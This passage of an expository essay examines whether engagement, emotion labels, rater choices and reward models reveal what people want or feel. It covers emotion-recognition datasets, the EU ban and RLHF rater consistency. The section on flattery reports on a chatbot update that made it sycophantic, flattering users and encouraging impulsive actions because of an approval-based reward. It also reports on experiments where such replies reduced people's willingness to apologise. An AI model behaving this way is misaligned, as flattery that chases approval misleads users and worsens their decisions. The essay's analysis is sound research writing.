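A platform could randomly assign users to feeds that rank the same pool of posts either by predicted engagement or by predicted survey answers, and record how often they returned and how long they stayed. To measure benefit, researchers could message people at random times to ask about their mood, without mentioning the feed, and find out how much money they would accept to give up the platform for a month. Neither measure relies on the clicks or the survey question used to rank the feeds. Finally, everyone would try the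 other feed and then choose one to use for six months, starting a week later. The delay is useful because people choose less impulsively when the choice doesn't take effect immediately.

| Theory | Predicted result for the engagement feed | Feed that most people would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement reveals what people want | People use it more and benefit more | Engagement feed |
| Impulse and reflection diverge | People have longer sessions but benefit less, and some eventually quit | Survey feed |
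| Survey answers mostly reflect what sounds respectable | People criticise it but benefit at least as much and keep using it | Engagement feed |

How well engagement measures satisfaction could differ by subject. Engagement might be a good measure for cooking videos but a poor one for politics, so the platform should also test feeds that use survey answers only for political posts.

The groups would have to be large. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), finding a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, and finding one of 0.01 takes about 157,000, though a large platform could manage either.

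The companies may fear that a less engaging feed would cost them advertising revenue. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, offers some reassurance. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile political posts down the feed in that experiment did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

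Outside researchers can use browser extensions to run a smaller version of the experiment without a platform's permission. But they can't measure how creators would respond, because someone who makes a living from angry videos has no reason to stop when only a few thousand viewers get a different feed. To measure that, a platform would have to change the feed for everyone in some randomly chosen countries or language communities, then compare what people post there two years later with what people post elsewhere.

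## Do facial expressions show what people feel?

Emotion-recognition software takes an image of a face and returns a word such as "angry" or "sad". An employer could use it to screen applicants in video interviews, and a school could use it to look for unhappy pupils. Developers usually train the software on photographs of strangers who were never asked what they felt, whereas a video platform can ask its users whether they enjoyed a post.

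With arrests and medical bills, the disputed theory links a record to what it stands for. In emotion recognition, choosing which labels to allow also introduces a theory, before anyone labels a face.

### Seven words for a face

One of the best-known training sets, FER-2013, contains 35,887 small greyscale photographs. Its creators searched Google for images matching 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged" (Goodfellow, Erhan et al., 2013, *Challenges in Representation Learning*). Human labellers removed mislabelled pictures, and the researchers sorted the 184 words into seven categories from an earlier dataset: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. A model trained on FER-2013 can output only these seven labels, so it must assign one of them even to a bored or confused person. Researchers still cite the dataset, for instance in *Event-Level Emotion Recognition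 in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis* (2026).

*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) describes a much larger collection, for which 12 hired annotators labelled about 450,000 faces from the internet. They could choose any of the same seven categories, contempt, or "none", which covered people who looked sleepy, bored, confused, ashamed or focused. One annotator labelled each image, except for 36,000 that two labelled independently. The two agreed on 60.7% of these. When one chose "happy", the other agreed about 80% of the time, but when one chose "none", the other agreed less than 10% of the time and chose "anger" 17% of the time. A face that looked focused to one annotator could therefore enter the dataset as angry.

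An emotion label can record three different things.

| What the label records | How researchers get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A pose | They ask someone to act out an emotion | 1,500 photographs of laboratory members, which Goodfellow used as a comparison for FER-2013 |
| An observer's judgement | They show the picture to an annotator | FER-2013 and AffectNet |
| A feeling | They ask the person in the picture | DEAP, in which 32 people rated music videos they had watched |

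### A typical face for each emotion

The categories come from the theory of basic emotions, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman developed from an idea of Darwin's. The theory holds that people in all cultures feel happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, that each emotion has a typical facial expression, and that these expressions evolved because they helped people communicate. A frightened face, for example, can warn a child of a dangerous animal.

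Even in its strongest form, the theory allows that angry people don't always scowl. *When You’re Smiling* explains that the theory's supporters attribute variation to other causes, such as people suppressing an expression or following their culture's rules about when to show one. An angry waiter who smiles at a customer is therefore consistent with the theory. The theory also doesn't require every emotion to have its own expression. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive expression, and an emotion can evolve without one if showing it to others would do more harm than good.

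The best evidence for the theory is that people in very different places match the same faces to the same emotions. In a 1971 study by Ekman and Wallace Friesen, 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people in Papua New Guinea listened to short stories and usually picked the photograph that the theory predicted. A 2002 analysis covered 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Depending on the emotion, participants on average chose the expected answer for 72% to 93% of faces from their own culture and 58% to 88% of faces from other cultures.

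### Many faces for each emotion

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett defends a rival view, the theory of constructed emotion. She argues that the word "anger" covers a varied collection of episodes, and that the brain constructs each one from the situation, the state of the body and past experience, using concepts that people learn from those around them. A person may scowl at a rival, smile at a boss and cry in front of a partner, and be angry each time. Ekman would say the smile hides the real expression of anger, whereas Barrett sees it as one of the ways people express anger.

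*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Barrett and Ekman disagree less than they think, because each attacks a view that the other doesn't quite hold. They still disagree about how much expressions vary, and companies that sell emotion recognition need that variation to be small.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the matching experiments exaggerate agreement because nearly all give participants a short list of words or faces. Someone who sees a scowl and has to choose from six emotions will probably choose anger. When other experimenters paired scowls with suitable stories, participants called them "determined" or "puzzled". With certain lists, people even agreed that a frowning face showed fear. In early studies, some participants in remote societies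 said things like "she is just looking", and the researchers then asked them for an emotion word instead.

Later studies with fewer constraints found less agreement. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 65% of answers for a scowling face were words for anger, but people often used those words for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat.

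### How often angry people scowl

Matching experiments show what people think a face means. To find out how faces move during an emotion, researchers have to provoke the emotion, check that it occurred and record the face. Barrett and colleagues report a statistical summary of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry.

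People scowl when angry more often than chance would produce, so a scowl is some evidence of anger. How strong that evidence is depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which most studies don't report. Suppose an office worker is angry in 20 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 5 of those 20. If the worker also scowls in 5% of the other 980 moments, while concentrating or squinting at a screen, that adds 49 scowls. Software that reported anger at every scowl would be right 5 times out of 54 and miss 15 of the 20 angry moments.

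Defenders of basic emotions can reply that a film clip in a laboratory provokes only mild feelings, and that people restrain themselves when a scientist is watching. Studies of judo fighters who had just won a match partly address the first objection, because the winners' feelings were hardly mild. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is supposed to show real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. Exhaustion and relief may have complicated the winners' expressions, however.

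Professional actors don't consistently make the expected faces either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately consistent and distinctive.

### Six million videos

The most impressive evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). The researchers used neural networks to find 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and recorded how often each kind occurred in thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each kind was associated with particular contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions.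 In a University of California article by Yasmin Anwar, Dacher Keltner says this supports Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in their faces.

The study is so large that the links between expressions and contexts are hard to dismiss as local customs. But it didn't measure what anyone in the videos felt. According to ZME Science, the researchers first trained the network on expressions labelled by English speakers in India, so its 16 categories are also observers' judgements in English. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) describes the project as an analysis of everyday life, but people choose which videos to upload and often perform for the camera.

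The 70% also doesn't mean that people make the expected face 70% of the time. Suppose that in every region, people scowl in 4% of videos of lost matches and 1% of videos of weddings. The association would be fully preserved across regions, yet 96% of the videos of lost matches would contain no scowl. The 70% from Cowen and colleagues and the 22% from Barrett and colleagues can therefore both be correct. And if there are 16 recognisable expressions, the seven labels in FER-2013 are too few even on Keltner's view.

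*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring feelings. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings. An employer using software to read emotions from faces would also need to know how often it misjudges an individual on a single occasion.

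### Why a high test score doesn't help

The winner of the contest that introduced FER-2013 matched 71% of the labels in the test data. *Facial Expression Recognition using Deep Learning* (2020) reports about 75% for the best published models and about 65% for people. These figures measure agreement with the labels, which are people's judgements of photographs, so they don't show that software reads emotions better than people do.

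Suppose the labels match what people felt in half of the photographs. A model that agrees with 75% of the labels could then be right about the feeling in anywhere from 25% to 75% of the photographs, depending on which labels it disagrees with.

A model could score highly under either theory. If Ekman is right, it may have learned to recognise emotions, and if Barrett is right, it has learned which faces annotators associate with which words. When a man scowls in concentration and both the annotator and the model label his face "anger", the model's answer counts as correct. The test can't be used to detect that "concentration" is missing from the model's list of labels, because the test labels omit it too.

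When two annotators disagreed about an image in AffectNet's test set, Mollahosseini and colleagues used the emotion in the original search term if either annotator had chosen it. Otherwise they picked one of the two answers at random, which they did for about 28% of the test images.

### Labelling the expression and not the feeling

Some developers reply that their software labels only expressions. AffectNet's annotators, for instance, had to say which emotion a face depicted, and nobody claimed to know what the person felt. This is a fair defence of the dataset, and such labels have legitimate uses. An animation studio might use them to predict whether viewers will think a character looks sad.

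Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, took this approach much further. Several of them work for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition models. The team asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and rate each expression, in their own language, for 48 emotions and mental states. A model trained to predict these ratings found 28 dimensions of meaning. Using a longer list and local languages avoids much of the difficulty with seven English words, but the ratings still describe what people take an expression to mean.

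Customers can be misled if they read the label "anger" as a report of a feeling. Barrett and colleagues think it more accurate to say that the technology detects facial movements. Software can report these directly using the Facial Action Coding System, which names movements, such as "brow lowerer", without interpreting them as emotions. Some developers then translate the movements back into emotions, using rules that rely on a theory of emotion. For example, EmotioNet, a dataset of a million images, labelled a face "happily surprised" if the brows were up, the lips were apart and the corners of the mouth were raised.

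A developer could also limit the claim to whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant. When Hadza participants matched faces to stories, they did better than chance only if one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. AffectNet's annotators also agreed more about how positive a face looked than about how excited it looked. However, a developer still couldn't use this label to tell whether a smiling employee is happy or just being polite.

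Microsoft once said on its website that people everywhere communicate emotions through particular facial expressions. In 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw its emotion-recognition feature, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, and the sale of systems for this purpose. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

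The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, express serious concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. They list its main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues identified in 2019. European law has in effect sided with the sceptics, at least on whether the evidence is good enough to justify using emotion recognition on workers and students.

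The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret this exception narrowly, so an employer cannot use it to justify monitoring staff for stress or burnout. The Act does not count pain and tiredness as emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that detect a drowsy driver. The Act also allows software to detect a smile if nobody uses the smile to infer an emotion. A developer who claims to label only expressions can therefore comply with the law, even though an employer would break it by using those labels to decide which staff are unhappy.

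Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, though the Act classes it as high-risk and requires organisations to tell the people they use it on. Under the guidelines, a call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. Weak science alone wouldn't justify this distinction, since software that misreads employees will misread customers too. The recitals also refer to the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse to be monitored and may lose a promotion if the software wrongly labels them as hostile.

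Better evidence for the software would weaken the first reason but not the second. In *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, Goldenfein (2019) had already argued that the law should limit the authority of purely computational judgements about people, even when no one has found bias or error in them.

### Asking the people in the pictures

Barrett and colleagues recommend studying individuals closely across many ordinary situations and letting them describe their own experiences. Volunteers in several countries could wear small cameras that film their faces for a few weeks. At random moments, and after important events, they would describe their feelings in their own words before seeing any list of emotions. Researchers would also record what was happening and who else was there.

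They could then train one model on faces alone, another on situations alone and a third on both, and test all three on people not in the training data. If Ekman is right, the expected faces should be common when people are alone and feel an emotion strongly, rare when they don't feel it, and similar in every country. If Barrett is right, these faces should be uncommon even among people who are alone, and adding the situation should improve predictions a great deal. The volunteers should include people from small, remote societies, because Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous expressions there during emotional episodes.

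The study would rely on people's reports of their own feelings, which can be wrong, and there is no bodily measure to check them against. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. The results would therefore show only how often the software's word for a feeling matches the person's own, without settling what an emotion is.

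## Do raters' choices show what people value?

Chatbot developers ask raters which answer is better, so the label records the rater's own preference rather than a guess about what a stranger in a photograph is feeling. But for sixty years, researchers who study surveys and decisions have found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that a small change in wording can change the answer.

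Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. They find three assumptions in the method: that raters have preferences about the answers, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining the judgements of raters who disagree recovers the truth. AI researchers have mostly argued about the third, for instance in the work on hidden context. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to test the other two first, because no method of combining preferences can help if the raters had none.

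### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no stable opinion to report. Psychologists later found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% death rate.

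Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In each example, one person scored the same answer more than once.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | How to test for it | Example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but answers anyway | Ask again later | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
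| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | Ask in different words | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | The rater rushes or misunderstands the task | Change the order, and look for scores that make no sense | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Check that it survives the other tests | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political opinion |

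They found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a response a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so it was true almost by definition that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries fell into that category. A rater who scores each answer against others they have just read could also give "Hi there!" a 50 one day and a 100 the next without being confused.

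The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader count, 136 of 683 similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, the rater may have liked one answer better.

The evidence on wording is clearer. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Raters were much more consistent on the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, with 89% giving both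 versions similar scores. They were least consistent on the two technical pairs, about reactors and software security, perhaps because few of them knew enough to judge the danger. However, there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

Both sets of results come from scores, but most reward models learn from choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences, so these choices may be more stable than the political opinions Converse studied.

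### Removing the inconsistent raters

PluriHarms raters never scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed another way to measure each person's consistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of the rater's scores picked at random

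If a rater has a value of 1, their scores for privacy prompts, for example, are no more alike than their scores for a random mixture of prompts. Most raters had values below 1.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher, on average, than those from the less consistent half. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues mistakenly describe this gap as the shift in mean ratings from removing inconsistent raters. If both halves contribute the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

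They also report that, in simulated panels of five raters, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A score of 50 separated harmless from harmful. Panels this small are unreliable anyway. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time. In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. Some reversals therefore probably involve prompts on which raters were already almost evenly divided.

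A bigger difficulty is that a theme contains many different questions. Suppose two people score five prompts about self-injury, of which three are requests for methods and two are questions about how to keep someone safe.

| | Three prompts about methods | Two prompts about safety | Average | Variance | Inconsistency, if the random variance is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who thinks the whole subject is dangerous | 90, 90, 85 | 95, 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.01 |
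| Rater who makes an exception for safety | 90, 85, 90 | 20, 15 | 60 | 1,210 | 1.21 |

A developer who removed inconsistent raters would keep the first person and drop the second, who read the prompts more carefully. The example also reproduces the main finding, since the "inconsistent" rater gives lower harm scores on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern in the real data as a bias towards permissiveness among people with unstable judgements, but some of it could come from people with settled views who distinguish between prompts.

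They acknowledge that strict filtering can throw away valid judgements and leave open whether it would produce better reward models. Choosing consistent raters in advance would also be hard, because age, politics, education and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

### What "helpful" means

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and raters who understand it differently will choose different answers. For example, if a user tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job, one rater may choose the answer that explains unemployment benefits, another the one that offers sympathy, and a third the one that lists what to do this week. These raters may have the same values and differ only in what they take "helpful" to mean. Asking them again won't reveal this, because each will probably choose the same answer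 as before.

If raters value different things, a developer might reasonably train the chatbot to give different people different answers. If the raters only understand the word differently, that training would build a misunderstanding into the product, and the developer should rewrite the question instead.

To find out, the developer could ask raters to judge separately how informative, supportive and actionable each answer is. Raters who agree on all three but still disagree about which answer is more helpful must be combining the qualities differently. The developer could then give everyone the same definition of helpfulness and see whether the disagreement disappears. Even if it did, the result would be ambiguous, because a rater who believes that people need sympathy before advice has a view about values, and telling that rater to reward information would hide the view without changing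 it.

### Splitting a disagreement into its sources

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical framework for separating the reasons people label things differently. They treat each label as the result of what the item means to people generally, what it means to the particular rater, and several kinds of error. Applied to chatbot answers, it would separate four sources of disagreement.

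| Source | Example | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the item | Each answer contains a different mistake | Most raters find this pair hard |
| A rater's general habits | One person tends to choose the longer answer | The same person departs from the others on many pairs |
| Momentary noise | The rater is tired | The same person changes their choice on the same pair |
| Personal interpretation | One person takes "helpful" to mean supportive | The person disagrees with others on particular pairs, and keeps doing so |

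Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their decisions. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written each one.

All four sources contributed to the disagreement. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, ambiguous items had slightly fewer errors, and most of the variation came from differences between annotators. Annotators apparently stood by readings that others thought wrong.

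The study has only four annotators, so its estimates of how much people differ are rough. The researchers also identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, so the link between ambiguity and departures from the consensus is partly a result of their method. Two annotators who regularly agree may share a shortcut or training rather than a point of view. Still, if people have lasting disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another, they probably also have them about what makes advice helpful.

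### How a majority label comes about

Developers often discard the information that such an analysis needs. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on how people label data for machine learning. A standard practice is to collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority label, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a five-to-nothing vote. Dropping dissenting raters also improves the usual agreement statistics, so a dataset can look more reliable because it represents fewer views.

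Some annotators' disagreement never reaches the data. Munir and colleagues describe annotators who suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants, because a client who dislikes their answers may not pay them. These guesses could be consistent enough to pass a retest as genuine preferences, although they show only what workers believe the client wants.

Results also depend on who the annotators are. In one study that the review covers, changing the make-up of the "jury" whose labels counted altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

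Munir and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreement as evidence of people's different experiences, while Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some of it is noise. Both may be right about different raters. A rater who gives the same minority answer a month later has a view that a majority vote would erase, but one who reverses it for no reason probably doesn't. Most preference datasets record each person's answer to a question only once, so developers can't tell these raters apart and have to keep or discard both answers.

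### Preferring flattery

Even a stable preference can be a poor guide to what benefits people. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give more approval to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which it believes had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the chatbot used memory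 and recent information, and the account doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as the reward. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and it scored well on stored test questions. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It was therefore using approval to check a model trained on approval, which has the same problem as testing a risk tool on arrest records held back from its training data.

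OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, as longer experiments did for Facebook and YouTube, but it depends on people eventually noticing when a chatbot has given them bad advice.

The best experiments on this question suggest that people may not notice, at least at first. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, in the position of the person its members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic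 or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic replies | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed the effects in the table. If these ratings became training labels, a reward model would learn to favour the replies that left people more stubborn. A company that measured whether users came back would also have wrongly concluded that the sycophantic replies were better.

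Whether the flattered participants were worse off is partly a value judgement. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think the people in the imagined disputes should have apologised, though that verdict is also a majority label. In the real conflicts, no outsider knew who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured only intentions after a single conversation, not what later happened to the friendship or marriage.

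Each participant in the experiments saw only one kind of reply, whereas raters in chatbot training usually see two. A person who reads "you did nothing wrong" next to an answer that explains the other side may recognise the flattery and choose the other answer. A better test would show people both answers, record their choice, and ask them a few weeks later which one had served them better.

### Easy comparisons and close ones

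Defenders of using raters can reply that much of the raters' work is easier than judging a quarrel. When one answer gives the right date and another invents one, or one answers the question and the other ignores it, most attentive people will choose the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many such comparisons probably reflect stable preferences. Chew and colleagues' results also give the defence some support. Their model estimates a typical chance of about 90% that an annotator would accept a label and its explanation, but there were four annotators, so the plausible range is wide, from about 76% to 97%.

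Random answers also do limited damage. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B. If 30% of all raters choose at random, A still wins 71% of the time. Under the standard preference formula, A's lead shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.9, but the reward model still ranks it first. A shared habit can do more damage. If 40% of raters always choose the longer answer, and B is longer, A wins only 48% of the time and the reward model ranks B first.

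The defence therefore works well for obvious differences in quality, but less well for advice, politics and safety, where raters may share a bias or understand the question differently. Developers can increasingly check mathematics and code automatically, so the judgements they still need from people will tend to be contested.

### What asking again would settle

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At 50 cents a judgement, adding 500 repeats to a project of 10,000 judgements would raise its cost from $5,000 to $5,250. The developer could swap the order of the two answers in some repeats and reword the instructions in others.

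| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters agree with one another and with their earlier choices | One answer is clearly better, or the raters share a bias |
| Raters keep to their own choices but disagree with one another | They have different values or understand the question differently |
| Choices change when the order or the wording changes | The way of asking influences the answer |
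| Choices change even when everything stays the same | Raters have weak preferences, none at all, or little attention to spare |

Repeating questions would show how often developers are training on unstable judgements, which a dataset with one answer per rater to each question cannot show. Repeats would be less useful for deciding which raters to exclude, because 20 repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. The estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for an average over 500 repeats.

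Even a precise average would leave the last row of the table unresolved. Raters who have a weak preference on every pair, and choose the answer they favour 75% of the time, would make the same choice twice on 62.5% of pairs. So would raters who have a firm preference on a quarter of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Asking a third time doesn't help, because both groups would make the same choice all three times on about 44% of pairs. The figures differ only from the fourth attempt, and then only slightly, at 32% for the raters with weak preferences and 34% for those with some firm ones.

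Developers could more easily let raters say that they have no preference, and ask some of them for their reasons. A rater who chooses at random between two equally good greetings does no harm to a reward model, but one who chooses at random between two pieces of medical advice may not know enough to judge them, and the developer should ask a doctor instead.

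## Can assumptions be read out of reward models and preference data?

A developer who trains on a public dataset, or uses a reward model that someone else built, usually can't ask the raters anything. But a reward model will score any answer, so the developer can test thousands and see which score well. The developer can also search a dataset for what the chosen answers have in common. With these methods, researchers have found preferences that no developer intended, including some that did not come from raters. They have had much less success finding out why anyone should want those preferences.

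### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They computed each model's score for every possible one-token answer, so they didn't have to guess in advance what a model might favour. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

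Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the one built on Llama gave them to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minorities, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama model. The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalise these words because they appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. If so, the penalty could arise without any rater disliking the people concerned.

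As a check, they repeated the exercise with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". The ranking for "best" resembled the one for "greatest", but the ranking for "worst" was not its reverse, since evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, though being common doesn't make a word a better answer. After allowing for how positive each word is, this effect was clear in two of the ten models for "best" and eight for "worst". The researchers found similar biases in longer sequences of tokens. Still, chatbots mostly write paragraphs, and a low score for a single word doesn't show how a model scores a paragraph that contains it.

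### Values that no rater supplied

The "love" and "freedom" models had learned from the same comparisons, so the raters' choices could not explain the difference between them. To build a reward model, developers take a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, called the base model, and train it on raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether some of the base model's values survive this training.

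The researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. *Agency* words concern a person's own goals, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing. Both groups of models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of five and zero for the Gemma models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models.

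The same difference was already present in the base models. To measure it, the researchers used the fact that any two language models can be compared as if a reward had turned one into the other. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the implied reward is log q − log p. This formula exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by how likely the word is:

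score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma answers "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the unweighted reward is about 1.4 and the weighted score about 0.35. A stray symbol with a one-in-a-billion probability in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has an unweighted reward of 6.9 but a weighted score of practically zero. With the real models, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. To check the formula, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to use ten words about authority more often, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

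They then trained their own reward models on both base models, using the same data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing a third of the way through and never closed. Closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a Chinese family of models that leans towards communion more than Gemma does. A large gap also remained between another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that developer's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

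Developers who choose a base model are therefore partly choosing values, although most probably think they are choosing on performance and cost. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with one another and not with the raters, so the study can't show which model is closer to what people value. The raters may never have expressed a view on freedom or friendship. If few of the answers they compared differed in how much they stressed either one, their choices would have provided little information for correcting the base model.

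### What the chosen answers have in common

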